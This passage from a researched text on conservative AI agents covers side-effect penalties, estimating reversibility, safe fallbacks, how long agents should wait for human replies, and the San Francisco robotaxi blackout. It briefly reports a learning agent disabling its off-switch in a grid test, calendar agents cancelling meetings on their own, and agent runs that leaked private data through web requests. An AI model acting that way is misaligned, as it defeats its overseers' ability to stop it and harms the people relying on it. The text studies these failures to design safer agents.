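"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent, altered versions of AUP, and relative reachability with its original baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The tests used five grid worlds, and in each one the agent could cause one particular side effect.

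| Method | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping human | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
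| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, though five were enough in the crate test. This supports the idea that most goals depend on the same few resources, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one too. But the successful version planned with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. When λ was above 1, agents never reached the goal, because doing so would have ended their ability to pursue anything else.

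### Estimating whether there is a way back

Outside a small grid, an agent has to estimate what it can reverse. If it has a good simulator, it can save the current state, try many ways of getting back, and then reload. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses this method to label states in eight simulated robot settings. The search can miss a way back, so the method may label some recoverable states as unrecoverable.

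Other methods learn from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) records whether the agent returns to the same state within K steps and updates a running estimate Φ for each state and action:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

where y is 1 if it returned and 0 if it didn't, and α is a small learning rate. This measures how often the agent does return, which may be much less often than it could. The agent also has to take a permanent action at least once before it can learn that the action is permanent, which would be too late for the blue covering.

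*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a program to put pairs of events in chronological order, which it can learn from recordings without human labels. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible change probably separates them. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that this approach doesn't work once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach. Each moment then looks exactly like the next, so the order of events can't distinguish being stuck from resting.

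People can more directly label which states are reversible. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns from such labels and assigns irreversible states a value below that of earning the minimum reward forever. If every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, a person can find the first by binary search, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps.

Small errors in these estimates accumulate over a long run. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a permanent trap, the chance of avoiding one is 37 percent over 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and below 1 percent over 5,000. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent for agents that nobody reset. When a shelf within reach caught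 the falling objects, no run ended that way.

Steps that an agent can undo individually can add up to a lasting change. A cleaner can wipe away one wheel mark in a minute, but a robot that crosses the floor a thousand times may wear a track into it. The effort needed to undo the steps also adds up, and a designer who checks only whether each step is acceptable will miss the total.

### Restored files and sent messages

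Software agents often have backups, but reversibility still comes in degrees. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a private file |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | Creating a database table that the agent can delete, leaving a harmless trace |
| Hard to recover | Changing access rights that a person must restore |
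| Irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, has permission to write it back, and can be sure that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message doesn't meet the last condition, because the recipient may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call, rating 62 percent as having no effect and 21.5 percent as irreversible, with few in between. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, about half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and nearly all the others were more pessimistic.

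Even a successful restoration can do damage. In the researchers' file tests, an agent edited a file and then a second writer changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A merge method preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. An agent also can't reliably tell from an action's name whether it can be undone. After closing a browser tab, the researchers could recover an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chrome and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a richer editor was lost in all three.

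These results count against treating reversibility as fixed in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio that depends on its tools and is known before the agent starts. That could help with planning, but whether an agent can safely restore a file depends on what other people have done since. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a decision, and even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the system.

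Two actions that each look harmless can be irreversible together. For example, an agent may read a private file and then disclose some of its contents by including them in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A rule that required approval before changes would have paused 18 of these actions. A rule that also treated web requests made after the agent had read data as possible leaks would have paused all 29, but it would have required approval nine more times across 1,209 harmless runs.

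### When stopping is dangerous

Impact penalties usually assign no penalty to inaction, but that doesn't show inaction is safe. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their baseline represents what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action. The baseline separates harm the agent causes from harm that would have happened anyway. A fallback is meant to limit both kinds of harm, because both affect people.

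An agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing, as Lindner and colleagues note. This also distorts a side-effect penalty that compares each action with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline is a crash at every moment. The agent then incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

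SAE International's J3016 standard for automated driving describes a "minimal risk condition" that a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may reach it by braking in its current lane or driving to the side of the road. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car must begin a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

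A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how the choice between those maneuvers can go wrong. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had failed to track the pedestrian's position.

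Pulling over can be a sensible default after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. But the Cruise car had a person underneath it and should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how the software responds after a collision. A penalty on irreversible harm would not have helped unless the software had predicted that moving would cause such harm.

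Stopping during a critical maneuver can end a spacecraft's mission. At other times, safe mode is usually a good default when a reply from Earth takes hours. The spacecraft suspends nonessential work, protects its power and communications, and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, and engineers restored it despite a round-trip signal time of about nine hours. If it had paused like this at closest approach, the probe would have missed observations that nobody could repeat. The team therefore used an encounter mode for the flyby, in which the probe would try to correct a fault and return to its planned sequence.

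The Cassini spacecraft faced a stricter deadline when it reached Saturn in 2004. It had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit, and without enough braking it would have flown past the planet. Engineers programmed it to switch to a backup engine and continue if the main one failed, because waiting for advice would have been irreversible.

### A default for each kind of situation

A designer who relies on inaction has to decide what inaction means in each kind of situation and check that the result is tolerable. For the delivery robot, the list might begin like this.

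| Where the robot is when it becomes unsure | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, empty corridor | Stay put | Other people can pass |
| Fire door | Return to the last clear stretch | Stopping would block an escape route |
| Lift | Get out at the next safe floor | Stopping would put the lift out of use |
| Ramp | Hold the brakes on | Cutting the power might let it roll |

Each default also needs a time limit. Staying in the corridor overnight may be fine, but not if the robot is carrying medicine that must stay cold.

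Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build this choice into their method for supervising agents by assigning a baseline action to every state. Their limit on the rate of harm holds only if sufficiently cautious behavior is itself safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts write the safe policy, but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider designing a safe baseline an open problem for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving.

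The agent must also recognize which situation it is in, which the Cruise car failed to do. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool call it doesn't recognize as irreversible and asks for approval before running it. That works when waiting does no harm. A robot on an unfamiliar slope could roll downhill while it waits, so its designer needs to test the brakes there before anyone relies on stopping to be safe.

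## How long should an agent wait for a reply?

An agent that stays put and asks for advice has to decide how long to wait. A research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when its members let software agents manage their calendars. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each member had an agent that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give talks.

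The first version learned from its user's choices when to act and when to ask. If it asked and got no answer, it kept waiting. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the missing person's agent hadn't sent a message. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent made the decision itself. This helped, but one agent reached the limit and wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give.

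A third agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored how much the repeated delays would annoy everyone else. The time limit did not cause this failure.

### Weighing a better decision against the cost of waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation that has four ingredients:

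- Decision quality, Q: the expected score of a decision, which depends on who makes it.
- Response probability, P(t): how likely the person is to answer at time t.
- Wait cost, W(t): what is lost by leaving the decision unmade until time t.
- Buying time: an action, such as postponing the meeting, that reduces later wait costs for a price.

Suppose the agent asks, waits until time T, and then decides for itself. The expected score of this "ask, then act" strategy is

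∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers a reply arriving at any time before T. The second covers no reply arriving by then, in which case the agent incurs the full penalty for waiting and makes its own decision, which may be worse than the person's.

The formula explains why the five-minute limit sometimes worked. The limit scores well when the agent decides almost as well as its user, and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's. Response times also varied too widely for one limit to fit. Users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether they would give a talk.

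Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back if waiting loses points at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment. Suppose the delivery robot will take the long way, worth 3.3 points, if it gets no answer about the blue covering. A reply would raise its expected score by 4.9 points, to 8.2. Before subtracting the points lost by waiting, the robot gains about 1 point per minute by waiting for a person who replies in five minutes on average, and about 0.08 for a person who takes an hour. If waiting loses 0.1 points per minute, the robot should wait as long as necessary for the first person and not at all for the second. No limit in between is best, because the comparison is the same at every moment. A time limit makes sense only if waiting starts to lose points faster or a reply becomes less likely.

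How much an agent loses by waiting also depends on what else it could be doing. In Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share one person's attention, an agent with plenty of other work may lose nothing by waiting, because its task isn't complete until that work is done too. Searching existing records for the answer does slow the work down, because an agent can either search or work in each period, but not both. While it waits, the delivery robot could likewise drop off its other parcels before returning to the corridor.

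### How likely must a reply be?

For a single decision about whether to wait, a simpler calculation is enough. Suppose waiting costs the robot 1 point whether or not a reply comes. Let p be the probability of a reply, F the expected score of its fallback, and B the expected score of the best thing it could do now. Waiting is better if

8.2p + F(1 − p) − 1 > B, or p > (B + 1 − F) / (8.2 − F)

The table compares waiting with two alternatives, crossing at once (B = 4.2) and taking the fallback at once (B = F).

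| Fallback if no reply comes | Expected score of fallback | Reply probability needed to beat crossing at once | Reply probability needed to beat the fallback at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long way | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The third column shows that a cautious fallback can discourage the robot from asking if it applies only after the robot has asked. When the chance of a reply is 50 percent and the robot must stay put if none comes, it does better to cross without asking. The designer can prevent this by forbidding the robot to cross without an answer, whether or not it has asked. The last column then applies, and the robot should wait even for a fairly unlikely reply, because its alternative is so poor.

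These thresholds correspond to waiting times. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting one by time T is 1 − exp(−T/m), where m is the average response time. The chance reaches 0.39 after about two and a half minutes when the average is five minutes, half an hour when it is an hour, and a full day when it is two days. The robot should wait that long only if it still loses no more than 1 point by waiting.

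### Buying more time

An agent can sometimes reduce the harm that waiting causes. If a user is late for a meeting, postponing it by 15 minutes gives the user longer to answer and keeps colleagues from waiting in the meeting room. If the agent leaves the question with the user after the delay and finally decides itself, Scerri and colleagues call the strategy "ask, buy time, ask again, then act".

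Suppose the agent buys v minutes at time Δ, for a price k. Its total cost by a later time t is

W(Δ) + [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] + k

The agent incurs the ordinary wait cost up to Δ. After that, the cost grows as if it were v minutes earlier. Suppose the delivery robot's wait cost is (t/10)², with t in minutes, because the person expecting the parcel grows more impatient over time. A 20-minute wait would add up to 4 points. If the robot instead sends a message after 10 minutes saying it will be 10 minutes late, and the message adds 0.5 points for annoyance, the total after 20 minutes is 1 + (1 − 0) + 0.5 = 2.5 points.

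The expected score of the whole strategy has three parts: a reply before the delay, a reply after it, and no reply by T. In each, the agent subtracts the penalty accumulated up to that point from the quality of the decision. Extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it will probably be wasted if a reply is very unlikely, and the agent won't need much of it if a reply is very likely.

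Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of delays is best in every setting. For meetings, each delay annoys people more than the last, so one long delay comes out better in the calculation than many short ones. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times could not compare these options.

### What happened when the agents used the model

The researchers built the model into a planner with about 2,800 possible states for each meeting, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and how often the agent had already delayed the meeting. The planner ruled out a fourth delay. The researchers also calculated expected scores for simple strategies, shown below for a small meeting in which the user was an active participant.

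| User's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign is informative. The other columns show that asking is usually worthwhile if the agent is prepared to take back the decision. For a large meeting when the user was away and had no active role, asking first scored 14.6, the same as acting at once.

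Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or canceled, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays themselves. After the new planner replaced the learned rules, the agents never repeated the earlier disasters. Their remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

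This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but it is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the researchers were among the users. People also adapted to the agents, with some arriving a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to test whether complicated strategies were useful elsewhere. In 70 percent of them, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it there. When the harm grew quickly, the agent did best to give that person a brief chance to decide and then act itself. Longer strategies were most useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate.

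In the meeting planner, the agent also asked most often when delaying the meeting would do moderate harm. It had little need for the user's opinion at either extreme. If a delay would do little harm, ordering one by mistake wouldn't matter much, and if a delay would be very harmful, the agent could confidently rule it out.

When conditions hardly change, a simple time limit may be enough. The group used auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings, and the agents had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. A three-line program that followed "ask, then act" closed three past auctions at nearly the same times as the full planner. In one, the planner stopped with 25 percent of the time left and the simple program with 26 percent.

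Users could also forbid certain actions. Some stopped their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in particular situations. The planner gave these rules priority over its expected score and worked backward from them, so if every action in some state was forbidden, the agent avoided any step that might lead there. A robot barred from crossing the covering without permission needs to plan ahead in the same way, or it could drive into a narrow corridor where crossing is the only way out.

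Mirsky and colleagues recommend strategies of this kind for today's language-model agents. They add that the underlying models must account for uncertain tool results, permissions, reversibility and whether a person is available.

### Waiting without knowing the odds

All these calculations need an estimate of how soon someone will reply. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) studies a case in which the robot could manage without that estimate. The CoBot robots carried objects around a university building but had no arms, so they needed someone to press the lift buttons. A robot could wait by the lift for a passerby or go and interrupt someone in an office.

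The researchers first modeled arrivals at the lift as equally likely at any moment, and found that the robot would never give up waiting, the same result that Scerri and colleagues proved for steady costs. The researchers then turned to the problem of whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how often you will ski. A safe rule is to rent until you have spent the price of the skis, and then buy them. You will never pay more than twice what you would have paid if you had known how often you would ski.

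For the robot, this means waiting at the lift for as long as fetching someone should take. If fetching help takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes, so it should have help within about six. In simulations of two floors, getting help by waiting at the lift took an average of 5 minutes on one floor and 10 on the other, while going straight to an office almost always took less than three. Waiting first and then going took between the two. It also halved the number of offices the robot visited on one floor and cut it by 20 percent on the other, compared with going straight to an office. In a preliminary trial, a real robot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone.

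The delivery robot could use the same rule while it waits for an answer about the covering. Going around without a reply loses 4.9 points compared with getting an answer, so the robot would wait until it had lost another 4.9 points by waiting, and then go around. It would lose at most 9.8 points in total, but if the building is empty, it would lose all 9.8 every night. The rule limits losses when the robot doesn't know how likely a reply is, but a robot with a duty roster can estimate this and do better.

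### Learning who answers and who is right

A robot can estimate from experience how likely a person is to reply. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, assigned each potential helper an availability, the probability that the person answers, and an accuracy, the probability that an answer is correct.

The operator's error rate and the robot's fallback both affect how long waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the delivery robot asks whether it may cross, and the operator is wrong one time in ten. If the robot crosses after a "yes" and goes around after a "no", a reply raises its expected score to 7.2, compared with 8.2 if the operator were always right. For waiting to beat crossing at once, the probability of a reply must then be above 0.48 instead of 0.39 if the fallback is the long way, and above 0.72 instead of 0.63 if it is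 staying put.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their method on a small navigation problem. A robot that wasn't sure of its location could ask one of two people where it was, then had to choose between an exit worth 10 points and one worth −10. One person answered 70 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The robot's estimates of these rates started at zero and reached 67 and 41 percent over the course of 5,000 runs.

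A robot that experimented to learn the true figures earned an average of 3.0 points per run, compared with 5.6 for one that already knew them and 4.7 for one that always followed its current best plan. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer experimenting, because the robot that always followed its current best plan earned very little when it happened to start with the less available person. They also applied the model to part of a real building with 37 offices. The planned route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to be in.

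In their model, the robot loses 1 point when a person answers and none when nobody does. This makes it reasonable to ask people who probably won't answer, but it leaves out the time the robot spends finding out that they won't. In the model, asking the same person again also differs from taking a second reading with a noisy sensor, because a repeated question is unlikely to bring new information. A robot that gets no answer should therefore choose the best action available without help.

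A single figure for availability can still mislead, because the same person may be free at ten and rushed at eleven. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates people's general helpfulness from their circumstances. In an online game, 140 people did maintenance tasks in a virtual office while a lost robot occasionally asked them to lead it to a room. Of 1,260 requests, people helped correctly with 29.3 percent, clicked "can't help" for 21.3 percent and ignored 45.3 percent. The rest were mistakes or inaccurate help.

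From these responses, they fitted the formula

probability of help = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ)))

Here h is a person's general helpfulness, with an average of zero, b is busyness, the share of the available time that the person's own task requires, and ρ is how often the robot has asked in recent encounters. If the robot has asked in 40 percent of them, an average person helps 49 percent of the time when free, 20 percent when b is one-seventh, and 4 percent when b is one-third. Differences between people are just as large. When b is one-seventh, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average helps 74 percent of the time, and someone one standard deviation less helpful than average helps 2 percent of the time.

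If an operator's replies followed the same pattern, then under the 0.39 threshold the delivery robot should wait for an average operator who is free, but not for one who is even moderately busy. The comparison is imperfect because a person who clicks "can't help" has replied, but without giving the robot what it needs.

Nanavati and colleagues then tested three robots with another 100 people. The robots earned 1 point for each correct room and lost 0.2 for each request. The robot that considered both personality and circumstances averaged 2.74 points, compared with 1.87 for one that treated everyone alike and 1.80 for one that ignored circumstances. It asked 7.8 times in 20 encounters, while the others asked 9.6 and 10.4 times, and it received slightly more help. These were paid participants in a game, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real office. The researchers also warn that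 a robot that seeks out helpful people may unfairly burden them, and that those people may disproportionately be women.

### What an open choice is worth

Waiting has a further benefit if the action can't be undone. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Developed land can't be preserved later, so preserving it for now keeps both choices open. The extra value of being able to choose after learning more is called option value, or quasi-option value.

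Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for two periods. Let X be the later benefit of preserving the land and Y the later benefit of developing it. Then

option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the true benefits before choosing. The second is the result for someone who has to choose using averages. The difference can't be negative, since someone who learns the true benefits can always ignore them and choose using the averages.

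The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a forest that is worth either 320 or 60 if preserved, and 140 if farmers clear it in the second period. If the two values are equally likely, an owner who learns which is correct will preserve the forest when it is worth 320 and clear it when it is worth 60, for an average of 230. An owner who never learns will preserve it either way, for an average of 190. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 40.

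For the delivery robot, the corresponding figure is 8.2 − 4.2 = 4 points, which is also the value of an answer that is sure to come. If an answer comes with probability p, the option is worth 4p, so losing 1 point to wait is worthwhile when p is above 0.25, the threshold in the first row of the earlier table. The ability to learn before an irreversible step is enough to justify this conclusion, even if the robot is neither averse to risk nor pessimistic about the covering.

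But Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if waiting brings no information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that the original argument assumed information would arrive over time whatever the decision-maker did. If the robot's questions go to an account that nobody will ever read, p is zero and the option is worth nothing. The robot may still have good reason to stay off the covering, because staying off limits the harm it can do. But it has to justify that choice by the −40 in the table or a cautious rule such as the tail average, without counting the benefit of a correction that will never come.

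When operators are away only for the night, someone can answer in the morning, so leaving the floor intact keeps a useful choice open. The robot has to weigh that against the harm of delaying the parcel all night. The OECD also notes that waiting can itself cause permanent damage, as when countries postpone action on climate change while they study it. If the robot is carrying medicine that will spoil by morning, both crossing and waiting close off a choice, so option value no longer clearly favors waiting.

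### What an agent can infer from silence

An agent learns more from silence about whether anyone is available than about what they want. Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is an even chance that someone is on duty, and that anyone on duty would reply in five minutes on average. After five minutes of silence, the chance that someone is there falls to 27 percent, and after ten minutes to 12 percent. If the robot loses 0.1 points per minute of waiting and its fallback is the long way, it should give up after about 11 minutes, because a reply has become too unlikely to justify waiting longer, even though the penalty per minute stays constant. If it were certain that someone was on duty, it should keep waiting.

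A robot should be careful about attributing a missed reply to a particular person. When the robot in the study by Rosenthal and colleagues was lost, it couldn't tell which of two people had failed to answer. It divided the blame according to where it estimated it was, so someone who always answered could end up rated as unavailable. Nanavati and colleagues designed their robot to update its estimates of people slowly. Their model mispredicted 22 percent of responses, and someone who ignores one request may just be busy.

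People can also agree in advance on what silence will mean. An operator might tell the robot, "I'll object within five minutes if you shouldn't cross." Computer scientists call this kind of silence a null message. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits Leslie Lamport with pointing out that null messages can carry information in synchronous systems, where messages arrive within a known time. Without such a limit, the robot could never tell whether the operator hadn't objected or the objection was still on its way.

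A broken link produces the same silence. In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) study how machines can communicate through silence when some of them may have crashed. They use what they call a silent choir. If several machines would each have sent a warning, and they can't all have failed, then silence from the whole group is informative even though silence from any one of them might not be.

In the earlier example of a watchful supervisor, silence lowered the estimated chance of ruin from 10 percent to about 1 percent, assuming the link worked. If there is a 20 percent chance that the link is down, silence lowers the estimate only to 3 percent. If a second supervisor with an independent link is also silent, the estimate falls below 1 percent. If the two supervisors share a link, it falls only to 2.3 percent, because a single fault would silence both.

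If the operator and the robot agree that silence means "go", the robot will treat a broken link as permission. When crossing a floor could ruin it, they would do better to agree that the robot will cross only after an explicit "yes". A broken link would then delay a parcel or send the robot the long way around.

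## What happens when many machines need an answer at once?

An agent that relies on reply times measured on ordinary days can misjudge the wait on an unusual day. On the evening of December 20, 2025, a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco sent its remote staff far more questions than usual. Replies that normally took seconds came so slowly that some cars stood waiting at intersections.

### The San Francisco blackout

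A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that going through is safe and appropriate, and then waits until they answer.

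The cars therefore had a rule for dark signals. The uncertainty was about whether to proceed at a particular intersection, not about what people wanted, and Waymo's account doesn't mention an ambiguous learned reward. The case is still relevant because the cars' fallback was to wait in place until a person answered.

Signals began to fail by noon, but Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

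Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some cars stopped more than once, but a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts the stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

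Waymo says some of these stops resulted from congestion, other people's erratic driving, or routine situations such as a crowded merge, rather than from dark signals. Its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings.

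These figures don't show how long the cars blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transit. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

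The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo car got in its way. Firefighters had to move one near the burning substation at about 2:20 PM, so the evening surge in requests can't have caused that incident. In the other two cases, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled car blocked its route, and another car blocked a street that a fire crew needed.

The city calculated from Waymo's percentage that people had to retrieve cars up to 64 times. Waymo notes that some of those cars were already parked out of traffic. The company knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves, while the city documented at least four. The city also says that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that its records miss incidents because staff were busy with emergencies.

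### How the backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived that evening or how long each took to answer, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 600 cars each send a request after every 20 minutes of driving, and 20 staff each answer one request a minute. At first, 30 requests arrive per minute and staff answer 20, so the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute.

The growth then slows, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If B cars are waiting,

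growth per minute = (600 − B)/20 − 20 = 10 − B/20

Starting from no backlog, this gives B = 200 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) after t minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Minutes until a new request gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 2 |
| 10 | 79 | 4 |
| 20 | 126 | 6 |
| 55 | 187 | 9 |

The backlog levels off at 200 cars, a third of the fleet, and each car waits about 10 minutes per question. Stopped cars can also create problems for the cars behind them. If the congestion makes each moving car ask every 10 minutes instead of every 20, the backlog levels off at 400 cars and the wait rises to 20 minutes.

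With half as many cars, there would be hardly any delay. Call centers plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote help for driverless cars. Let N be the number of staff and A the average number of requests that arrive in the time one person takes to answer one. The chance that a request has to wait for someone to be free is

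W / (S + W), where W = (Aᴺ/N!) · N/(N − A) and S = Σ Aᵏ/k! for k = 0, …, N − 1

With 300 cars, A is 15. About one request in six has to wait, and the average delay before someone is free is about two seconds. With 600 cars, A is 30, and the formula no longer applies because 20 staff can't keep up with the requests. This may be why Waymo's confirmation checks, which date from its early deployment, worked during smaller outages.

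Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when one car meets a double-parked van and another a closed lane. If each of the 600 cars sends one request an hour, fewer than one request in 200 has to wait. A blackout causes many cars to send requests at the same time for the same reason, so staffing based on ordinary days will be too low.

Long waits can occur even when the average workload is low. Suppose 100 cars ask for help at once, each request takes a minute to handle, and no more arrive for an hour. A staff of 20 is busy for only 8 percent of that hour, yet the last cars wait four minutes before anyone looks at their requests. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) found in *Beyond Safety Drivers* that such batches strongly affect a support center's performance. In their main example, a batch comes from a single car that sends staff many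 simulated versions of what might happen next. They still conclude that remote support needs substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

Hiring enough staff for the worst case would remove much of that saving. Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all needed help at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country.

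Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, compared with one for every 30 in the illustrative fleet. But Waymo's staff normally answer in seconds, so each can handle more requests than the staff in the example.

### Waiting when everyone else is waiting

A surge also changes how long an agent should wait. If a car estimates reply times from ordinary days, its estimate will be least accurate when many other cars are asking too. Its request can also delay other cars. Once there is a backlog in the example, each extra request takes a minute of one person's time and delays every car behind it by three seconds. With 100 cars behind it, that adds five minutes of waiting in total, which a calculation of only one car's wait would leave out.

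The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. If five cars are stuck in a line and staff answer the four at the back first, those four still can't move until the front car gets its answer.

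A car may also respond differently to a late reply than to a lost connection. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that if a car loses contact with remote staff, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the blackout, some cars waiting for a reply stayed at the intersection. If the cars already had the pull-over rule in December, a slow reply left them in a worse place than a lost connection would have.

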